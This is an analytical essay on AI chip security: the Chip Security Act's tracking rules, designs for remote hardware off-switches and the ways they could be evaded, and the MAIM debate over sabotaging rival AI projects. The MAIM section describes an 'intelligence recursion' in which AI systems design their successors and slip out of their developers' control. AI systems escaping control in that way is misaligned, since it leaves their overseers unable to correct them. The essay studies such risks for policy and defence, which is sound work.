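Supporters of the Chip Security Act then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 4 December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that they had succeeded. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose agreement they needed, and he had agreed the day before. People familiar with the talks told her that the text had changed very little. At that point Congress had not released the final wording and still had to pass the defence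 bill, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a version for the defence bill on 28 June, and the final text may differ from it. Under this version, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for data centre accelerators that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, which means a country under an American arms embargo or another that the department names. Commerce may accept any of the following:

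- regular audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- regular statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another reliable firm that all the chips are accounted for, if the department is satisfied that an American parent or subsidiary keeps secure control of them
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- another method, or a combination, that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

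The department may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so an exporter might never have to use pings. The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law, and the dates below assume this happens on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to use | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
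| Final rule, with mechanisms compulsory for exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of better mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Decision to require the better mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims legal expertise, compares these periods with those in the May 2025 version of the bill. That version allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms and one year for the assessment of better ones. It also said that the Commerce Department "shall" require the improvements, where the newer text says "may". Rehman blames pressure from industry, but notes that the periods are only upper limits, so the department could act sooner.

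A smaller change affects the duty to report chips that stop responding. The committee's March text, as Rehman quotes it, requires a rule making companies report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. In Huizenga's June version, the rule only "may include" this duty. If Commerce leaves it out, a company that notices a chip has stopped responding would not have to tell anyone under this rule.

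The Act does not require remote disabling. Under the June text, nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a location mechanism that needs new hardware or a feature that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a ban on kill switches. The wording seems weaker than that, since it does not expressly forbid the department from using other powers to require them.

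For ordinary theft, the Act would help only indirectly. It does not cover chips inside the United States, and a server that thieves move across town in an approved country has not reached a destination of concern. The most useful provision for that server's owner may be the one that allows but does not require Commerce to record the location and current user of every exported chip. Police who find a suspicious server could then look up who should have it. IAPS also recommends combining pings with a central register, and Rehman would make the record compulsory.

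### Whether it can work, and at what price

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), former congressional staff told the news site Semafor that in 2025 NVIDIA had privately said the tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fake.

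Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, gives a different account. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed that they could do what the Act requires, and that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that, according to Foster, they never put this in writing, and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The claim therefore rests on Foster's memory of those discussions, and he wants the bill to pass.

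Tracking a cooperative customer's newer chips appears feasible, since NVIDIA now distributes software that estimates which country a chip is in and intends to require some customers to use it. It is less clear whether the method would work against a determined smuggler. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, and no public trial has tested this. The trade associations want the method validated at a global scale before any requirement begins. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it, and that chips are being smuggled in the meantime.

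NVIDIA also doubts that the problem is large enough to justify the effort. In October 2026 it called the known diversion "insignificant" and tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Whether it is right depends heavily on how much diversion goes undetected, and tracking is one of the few ways to find out.

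The pings themselves seem to cost little. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and, according to Infobae, CSET concluded in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest of the permitted options. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), Congress's budget office (CBO) estimates that the export-control bureau would need ten more employees, at a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. CBO also says that the Act's new demands on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, but this covers only information that companies without an export licence would have to supply. It leaves out most of what exporters would spend on audits or tracking, because CBO does not count licence conditions as mandates.

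Trade groups also fear losing customers to foreign rivals whose chips have no tracking. Supporters answer that the alternative is to refuse sales to whole regions. The June text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export powers have not dealt with the supply of untracked foreign chips. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

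On privacy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that operators already collect far more revealing data, such as each GPU's power use, and that a ping shows nothing about the work a chip is doing. It also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion. The June text does not guarantee this, because it lets the government verify locations itself and keep its own record of every exported chip and its user. A foreign customer could reasonably object to the American government knowing where its computers are, even if the data are only accurate to 50 miles.

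Data centres without an outside connection cannot answer pings, so they would have to rely on audits or signed statements. Rehman objects that the Act calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced. A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can bring missing chips back for the day or hide the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The Act does not prevent Commerce from requiring unannounced audits.

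Even a surprise visit can fail if the inspector only counts boxes. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. IAPS warns that video inspections are even easier to fake, perhaps with AI-generated images. An inspector on site could expose dummies by having each accelerator sign a random number, which a dummy cannot do. The signature would identify the chip, and the inspector would already know its exact location.

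None of this stops a chip that is already with a buyer beyond the reach of American law. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before they can connect and operate.

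## The case for remote off-switches, and the case against them

Someone who steals a tracked chip can stop it from reporting and go on using it. An off-switch prevents this because the chip works only while it keeps getting fresh authorization. A chip kept offline gets no authorization and stops working, wherever it is and whether or not anyone is looking for it. The owner doesn't need police, inspectors or help from the country where the chip ends up. Thieves who know this also have much less reason to steal the chip.

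Engineers usually call the method offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues describe the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. The chip then shuts down or slows down until its operator gets another licence. They suggest the method for exports to countries where theft or onward smuggling is likely. "Offline" means that the chip doesn't need an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the licence can also be delivered on a physical medium.

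There is no reliable way to send a shutdown command to a stolen chip if it is in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection. The proposals therefore work like a dead man's switch on a train, which stops the train when the driver lets go. The chip would turn itself off when an expected signal stopped arriving.

### Petrie's embedded off-switch

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed public design. (James Petrie also wrote the flexHEG report with Aarne.) Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would sit among the ordinary circuits of an accelerator. Each would control some minor operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or directing packets of data left or right. The blocks would work independently of one another, as follows:

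1. When the chip is switched on, every block starts with a usage allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number.
3. A controller on the chip collects these numbers and sends them to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
4. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence for each number with a private key that it keeps to itself.
5. Each block checks its licence with the matching public key, which is part of the circuit, and adds a set amount to its allowance.
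6. Every operation that the block controls uses up one unit. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

The random numbers prevent anyone from using a licence twice. If a million chips have 10,000 blocks each and renew their licences twice a day, they use about 36 trillion numbers in five years. The chance that a new number matches any of these is about 1 in 10²⁵, so a thief gains nothing by recording old licences.

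The allowances protect against ordinary theft mainly because they reset to zero when a server is unplugged, and a thief has to unplug it to carry it away. The length of a licence matters only if the machine keeps running, for instance because soldiers or intruders have taken over a whole data centre. They could use the chips until the allowance ran out, which might take hours or days.

The blocks would take up little of the chip. Most of each block is the circuit that checks the signature, which in a compact version needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, this makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. So 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. The share would be smaller on newer accelerators, which have more transistors.

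The blocks' reliability could be a bigger problem than the space they take up. Designers would have to fit them in without slowing the chip down, and one faulty block could make an otherwise good chip unusable. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a faulty one. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk with the methods they already use for a chip's other components.

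Computer security usually favours the attacker, who has to succeed only once. The security blocks are meant to reverse this. A thief would have to defeat all or most of them on each chip without damaging the circuits next to them. The most common tools for editing circuits are also too coarse for the smallest structures on a modern accelerator. The blocks in the main design hold no secret that a thief could extract, and a manufacturer could mix in blocks that use other kinds of cryptography, or none, in case someone breaks one kind.

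Petrie's paper mainly considers defence against a secret project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Defending against a state that openly attacks its own chips is harder, and the paper presents this as an ambition.

Deceiving the authorizer may be an easier way around the switch. In the main design, the blocks send only random numbers, which do not identify the chip they came from. A dishonest customer with 1,000 approved chips could submit the numbers from a stolen chip and leave one of the approved chips idle. The authorizer would receive the usual 1,000 requests. The switch would still limit how many chips the customer could run, but the stolen one could be among them. To prevent this, the authorizer could also demand an attestation from each chip, but then the protection would again depend on a secret key inside the chip. Petrie's paper does not cover how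 the authorizer decides whom to approve.

The random numbers also have to leave the building, which could make the model weights harder to protect. At 16 bytes each, 10,000 of them take up 160 kilobytes per chip. (Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes roughly fits 1,000 blocks.) A cluster of 100,000 accelerators that renewed its licences once a day would send out 16 gigabytes a day. RAND's fifth security level allows 50 gigabytes a month, which the cluster would use up in just over three days. An intruder might also hide stolen data among the numbers, since encrypted data looks random too. Petrie recognizes this concern, particularly for data centres with no outside connection.

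### The flexHEG interlock and the firmware option

The flexHEG designs put the check in one place. An auditable "guarantee processor" controls an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. If the licence has run out, the processor closes that path and the accelerator receives nothing to process. Petrie and Aarne point out that the interlock's designers can treat the accelerator as a black box. This makes it easier to adapt the interlock to different makes of chip, with less help from the manufacturers.

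An interlock could also enforce more detailed rules than on and off, such as which accelerators may exchange data. The parties to an agreement could change the rules later, but only if enough of those named in advance approved.

The interlock has to keep up with the traffic that passes through it. An H100 exchanges data with its memory more than 20 times as fast as with the rest of the server, so an interlock close to the chip needs to be extremely fast. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it in the network interface controller, which is easier and connects the server to the data centre's network. Other companies can already supply this component, and Amazon uses its own version as a security boundary between customers. However, a server can also load data from its own drives. Unless that traffic also passes through the interlock, the interlock would restrict a large cluster much better than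 a single stolen server that holds a complete model.

The quickest way to add a remote off-switch would be for manufacturers to update the firmware of existing accelerators so that they need occasional authorization. Many devices accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and some also reject older versions, which prevents a thief from simply reinstalling the previous one. But a skilled attacker with the chip in a laboratory can sometimes make it accept altered firmware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also concludes that firmware licensing would be relatively quick to introduce but might not withstand attackers with large resources. The update also has to be installed before the theft, because a thief has no reason to install it afterwards.

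| | Firmware licensing | flexHEG interlock | Embedded security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check takes place | Processors already on the accelerator | A separate processor on the data path | Thousands of places on the chip |
| What a thief has to defeat | The chip's check of its own firmware | One processor and the enclosure around it | All or most of the blocks, on every chip |
| New hardware | None | An added component or a new chip | A new chip |
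| What exists | Signed firmware and attestation on current chips | A prototype that measures power use | Published circuits for the main parts |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, compares the last two designs. The interlock is easier to protect physically because everything important is inside one enclosure, but a thief who gets past the guarantee processor defeats the whole system. Petrie's blocks have no such weak point, but they are spread over the chip with no common boundary. Nobody has yet published how much performance an accelerator would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

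Both designs exist mainly on paper. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Researchers have published compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, but no one has publicly demonstrated an accelerator with thousands of security blocks. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use in detail. This could help show what an accelerator is doing, but the prototype does not control the accelerator's data.

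The closest commercial product is probably Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra processor features when the customer buys a licence. Ansari compares it with a scheme described by RAND, in which an accelerator falls to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. The review also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that these would take another 4 years to become widespread. The total, 5.5 to 8 years, is close to the range that Petrie and Aarne give for protection built into the accelerator.

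### NVIDIA's objections

NVIDIA, which would have to build most of these switches, rejected the idea outright in early August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company argues that good security layers several safeguards so that no single weakness can shut a system down. A kill switch is a single control that can shut a system down, and hackers and hostile states would look for a way to use it. If they found one, the flaw would be permanent, because nobody can replace a circuit in a chip already sold.

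NVIDIA also points out that its processors are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as data centres. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in processor design, governments and companies worked together to remove them. NVIDIA argues that it would make no sense for a government to now require manufacturers to add a weakness.

NVIDIA's objection that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor does not apply to Petrie's switch, which would be public. He also wants auditors to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the design. The proposals concern AI accelerators, so the switch would not need to be in a CT scanner, but a failure could still affect hospitals and airports that rent computing power from a data centre using those accelerators. The objection to a single control is much stronger, and it applies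 to a public switch as much as to a secret one.

#### The dispute over the H20

NVIDIA's other main argument is that customers would stop trusting American technology. It had a recent example from the end of July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, met the company over what the regulator called "serious security issues" with the H20, an accelerator that NVIDIA sold in China. According to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator said that American AI experts had "revealed" that NVIDIA's chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied the charge. The quoted passage does not name the experts or explain how a shutdown would work.

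According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, NVIDIA published its statement days after the regulator announced the investigation. The American government had also just said it would allow H20 exports to China again. NVIDIA therefore had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers as well as a technical case to put to American lawmakers. This may explain why the statement rejects every version of the switch, though it does not make NVIDIA's arguments wrong.

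The suspicion lasted. In December 2025 President Trump said he would permit exports of the H200, a more powerful chip, but analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. It is hard to know how much of this expected reluctance came from fear of a hidden switch, because China also wants to develop its own chips. But NVIDIA faced the accusation even though its chips had no off-switch, and a real one would give foreign buyers a much better reason to worry.

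Ansari regards this political objection as more serious than the technical ones. Whoever can disable accelerators remotely has leverage over every country that relies on them, which many states would find unacceptable. The review therefore rates remote disabling as "speculative" politically, its lowest rating. Open designs and outside audits could convince a foreign buyer that a chip contains no hidden functions, but they would not reassure a buyer who understands the switch and fears that Washington will use it in a trade dispute.

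Export Compliance Daily reports that some technology policy experts opposed even location tracking, partly because more intrusive controls could follow. Their concern seems reasonable, because although the Chip Security Act would not require an off-switch, the stricter bill that Foster plans would come close to requiring one.

#### The Clipper chip

NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept keys that could decrypt them, an arrangement known as key escrow. NVIDIA says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, that the stored keys created a central target for attackers, and that the government's access destroyed users' confidence.

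The comparison with the Clipper chip works well for buyers' confidence, since few people want to buy a device that somebody else can control. It works less well for the engineering, because the chip's best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users evade the government's access while keeping the encryption, and did not expose them to hackers.

The keys also differ in what a thief could do with them. The Clipper keys could have let a thief read private messages, whereas the signing key for Petrie's switch would only let a thief keep chips running. It would reveal nothing about the data on any chip, and it could not turn a chip off, because no "off" command exists. To shut down somebody else's data centre, an attacker would have to stop its licences from arriving.

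### Lost keys, outages and the choice of signer

Such an attack is possible, and the thousands of security blocks don't prevent it. They provide redundancy against a thief, but all the honest owner's chips still depend on the same licensing service. This dependence is the strongest part of NVIDIA's case, and Petrie considers several ways the service could fail.

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips that depend on it would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, using hardware security modules and guarding the buildings. However, each additional copy is another that could be stolen. A thief who got the key could issue unlimited licences, making the switch useless on every chip that accepts them.

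To limit the damage from a stolen key, Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips. But the design builds the public key into the circuit, so the manufacturer would need to alter one of the masks, the templates from which it prints a chip, for each new key. It also couldn't replace a compromised key in chips it had already sold. The manufacturer could instead write the key into each chip after manufacture, but Petrie prefers to avoid this because someone might write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

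A broken network connection is easier to cope with. Licences could last for several days, and in an emergency the owner could use a satellite link or carry the numbers and licences on a storage device. But allowances return to zero when a chip restarts, so a data centre that lost both its electricity and its connection could not resume work until new licences arrived, however recently it had renewed them. A designer could let the allowance survive a power cut, but then a stolen server would also keep working until its allowance ran out.

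Several independent parties could share control of the licences, so that no company or government could issue them alone. This makes the power to issue licences harder to steal, but it can also make licences harder to get. Suppose there are five signers, and each is unavailable 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons. If all five have to sign, the owner cannot get a licence about 5 percent of the time. If any three are enough, this falls to about 0.001 percent, but a thief then needs only three keys. These figures would not hold for deliberate refusals, because allied governments might well refuse together.

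Shared control could also reassure a country that fears being cut off by a rival, as long as the rival cannot block a licence alone. But Ansari found no detailed design for shared control, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signer does not respond. An interlock could use a similar method inside the machine. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and requiring a majority vote, so that one faulty or compromised processor could not decide alone.

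#### A switch that the owner holds

An owner worried about theft could hold the key itself instead of relying on NVIDIA or a government. It could sign licences for its own chips at a well-guarded site away from the data centre, and refuse them to any chip that goes missing. A manufacturer could also ship the chips locked, so that any stolen in transit would not run.

NVIDIA seems to leave room for an off-switch held by the chip's owner. Supporters of kill switches often compare them to the functions that let people find or erase a lost phone. NVIDIA rejects the comparison, saying those functions are optional software that the user controls, not a hardware backdoor. An owner-held switch would also be under the user's control and could be optional, although NVIDIA might still object if it were built into the chip.

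Petrie mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as possible authorizers, but does not develop a version in which the owner holds the switch. That version would need a secure way to put each owner's key into the chip and to replace it when the owner sells the hardware. An intruder who gained access to the owner's signing system could issue or block licences, so the owner would take on risks that a central authority would otherwise have.

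An owner-held switch would do almost nothing against smuggling. A front company that buys accelerators for a forbidden customer is their legal owner, and would pass on the key or keep issuing licences. Only a switch held by someone else can stop those chips, so export controls cannot avoid the worst political problem. Against theft, an owner-held switch avoids that problem and offers most of the benefit.

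### Remote disabling in practice

Remote locks on other equipment have worked. In May 2022 CNN, relying on a Ukrainian contact, reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it went as far as Chechnya, where the thieves found they could not start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. The contact thought the thieves were looking for people to bypass the lock and might otherwise sell the machines for parts. The lock made the harvesters much less useful. Their satellite positioning showed where they had gone, but nobody could go to Chechnya to collect them.

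In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Dutch company ASML and its customer TSMC could remotely disable ASML's most advanced chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan. Nobody is known to have used this capability. The machines also need frequent maintenance from ASML, so an invader would probably have trouble running them even if nobody disabled them. Accelerators need far less help from their manufacturer, so a licence requirement would have to make them similarly dependent.

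Computer chips have had related functions for years. Petrie and Aarne mention Intel's Management Engine, a small processor inside many of the company's main processors, which has supported anti-theft protection and feature licensing. Such functions show that manufacturers can build and sell chips with this kind of control, but they have not been tested against an attacker with $1 billion and 10,000 stolen accelerators to unlock.

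There is no comparable record for exported AI chips. Sharma's November 2026 newspaper column *'Kill switch'* notes that there is no widely documented case of NVIDIA, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling chips over an export violation. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* points out that NVIDIA's tracking software cannot deactivate a chip, even when it shows the chip in a forbidden region. That did not change in late 2026, when NVIDIA became more open to export limits, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls a notable shift.

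## The case for destroying AI hardware by sabotage or attack

An off-switch works only if somebody built it into the chip before the theft, and NVIDIA's accelerators do not have one. If the machine is also in a country whose police will not help, the owner can do very little. A government can do more, because it has spies, hackers and armed forces. Some strategists think states must be able to use them to destroy dangerous AI hardware, and that the threat alone might prevent the worst uses of that hardware.

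The fullest statement of this view is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). It covers rival states' AI projects in general, including those running on hardware the rival bought or built legitimately. Only part of the argument applies to a stolen machine, which is a much smaller case.

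### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The paper's proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction or MAIM, is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, defines as a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument in reply to critics. (The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits.) It runs roughly as follows:

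1. A state that alone had ASI could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even be able to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use ASI peacefully. Russia, for example, would not accept such a promise from the United States.
3. The most plausible way to get that far ahead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously and design their own successors. The state that starts one might also lose control of the result, which would endanger its allies too.
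4. Rivals are able to stop such a project. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, its supply chains are fragile, and most laboratories have lax security.
5. A state that feared for its survival would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expects this has a strong reason not to begin.

A bid for dominance provokes sabotage, but ordinary AI development should not. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of responses that begins with espionage to find out what the rival is doing. Covert sabotage of its training runs comes next, followed by open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres. Each step signals growing alarm and gives the rival a chance to stop before the next one. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance which developments would lead to which steps.

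The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to wreck a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect states to need MAIM for some years, until they can verify one another's compliance with an agreement through methods such as location verification and data centre inspections.

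MAIM conflicts to some extent with protecting AI systems from theft. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. RAND's fifth security level is meant to keep out the most capable states, but MAIM works only if those states can spy on and disrupt a project. Protections against theft, such as encrypted drives, do not stop missiles, so the conflict mainly concerns the lower steps of the ladder, which supporters would much rather use.

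Most of the argument's premises fail for a stolen server. Eight accelerators can run a large model but cannot train a competitive successor to it, so the thief is not seeking dominance. Anyone arguing for force would have to show that the stolen model could help somebody do harm, such as carry out cyberattacks, and that no other copy exists. The argument applies better if an army captures a whole data centre with tens of thousands of accelerators, though the army would still need the staff and electricity to run it.

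### The CNAS report and the headlines about it

The idea reached a wider public in 2026 through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to the American government. On 27 August it published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match humans at a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than ASI. Its summary recommends that Washington use a scenario exercise to work out under what circumstances and how it might try to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Neither the summary nor the short description in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter that followed a few days later, mentions military strikes.

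Stokes discusses sabotage and attack in the body of the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage on how the lagging state could try to sabotage the leading state's systems through infiltrators or cyberattacks. Stokes thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He puts missiles and bombs last and, as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, calls them the option that "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". He still wants the government to consider them, including preventive strikes before China has AGI, and to weigh the risk of a general war.

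At an online event on 3 September, Stokes talked mostly about preparation. He said agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to how an earlier generation of policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked out the policy from the science.

The headlines turned an option to be studied into a recommendation. In TechRadar's headline, Stokes tells the United States to bomb Chinese data centres. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an AI-generated entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*. Wilkins and TechRadar also write that Stokes regards AGI as inevitable, but the summary assumes AGI only for the sake of the analysis and explicitly makes no judgement about whether or when it will arrive.

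*Military strikes on China's data centers*, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also warned that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers or power grids could count as a strategic threat. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". His criticism applies to the report as well as the headlines, because Stokes wants the government to consider preventive strikes among other options.

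The episode is a small example of a problem for MAIM, which depends on each side understanding the other's threats correctly. Within days, a Chinese newspaper presented a think tank's suggestion of an exercise as evidence of where American policy might be heading.

Stokes also supports MAIM less than the headlines suggest. He thinks a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength, which might sometimes prove unworkable. An earlier CNAS commentary (2025), which mentions military preemption among the proposals then circulating, recommends humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. If AGI brings power only slowly, a rival has much less reason to risk a war over it.

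### Finding the project and drawing the line

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, make the most detailed case against MAIM. They doubt that one state would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, and they thought it could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. This is reasonable if a recursion works as they expect, but nobody has observed one, and a government would have to decide on sabotage before knowing whether they were right.

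In an unsigned reply below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, someone who apparently worked on *Superintelligence Strategy* writes that stealing model weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. On this view, a state might steal a model for the same reason it would attack a data centre, with much less risk of starting a war.

Wildeford and Delaney also expect rivals to have trouble seeing the AI projects they are supposed to deter. Developers might spread training over many sites or hide a data centre underground, and rivals who can see the building still learn little about how capable the models inside it are. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would improve visibility. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but a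 government still has to know what it is attacking, and their proposals depend on cooperation that a state secretly seeking dominance would refuse.

A single hidden server is much harder to find than a large project, so the argument that AI hardware is too large and hot to hide applies only to data centres. Eight of NVIDIA's B200 accelerators give off a little under 10 kilowatts of heat, about what a powerful electric shower uses, which would not stand out in a city.

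Nuclear deterrence had an unmistakable trigger, the launch of missiles. AI development advances in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step should provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the trigger, in which a huge fleet of AI systems autonomously designs the next generation. They agree that "AGI" is too vague to be a useful threshold, but they argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

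This answers the claim that vague lines can never deter, but it does not show that a vague line would work here, since states may have left the American grid alone for many other reasons. "Full autonomy" is also a matter of degree, because a laboratory can hand over its research to AI systems one task at a time. David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja cite, argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to respond. They reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if the recursion proved faster. Theft is a much clearer line, because the machine either belongs to its holder or does not, though the owner may not know who crossed it.

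Uncertain attribution is a bigger problem for MAIM's escalation ladder than for a single act of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that an attacker could use AI to imitate another country's methods, so the victim might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can make a project fail whether or not the victim knows who did it, and that the prospect of failure deters by itself. That answers the objection for a single act, but the ladder's early steps are supposed to work as messages. A government that doesn't know who sabotaged its project doesn't know whose demands to meet, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

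### Escalation, and whether the threat would deter

The victim of an attack might also strike back. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If so, their threat to sabotage American projects would not be credible.

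Both sides therefore rely on much the same American nuclear threat. Hendrycks and Khoja use it to show that vague threats can deter. But if it deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter a cyberattack on a data centre that the government considers vital, and MAIM works only if rivals are willing to carry out such an attack. They also argue that self-preservation justifies sabotage, which explains why a state might want to attack, but the other side could still respond with something worse.

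Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The three argue that a threatened state would lose its project whether it gave the project up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, it might choose less risky methods, and if it refused all talks, its rivals would learn what it intended.

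The reply supports the claim that threats can make a dangerous project slower and more expensive, which is more modest than the claim that they deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja also say they do not believe a state would race whatever the consequences if it expected such a robust response, but they offer little evidence for this. Wildeford and Delaney add that sabotage may fail, and that a state can rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. Most estimates of the delay are in years, so an attacker might have to strike again.

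A leading state could also reject MAIM altogether by hardening its data centres, concealing its progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without close coordination about red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja think an opaque, hardened race would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards verification and enforceable agreements. Wildeford and Delaney see a treaty with agreed red lines as one possible path, but say they do not know whether states could make stable agreements on advanced AI, or whether a country would gain by making one.

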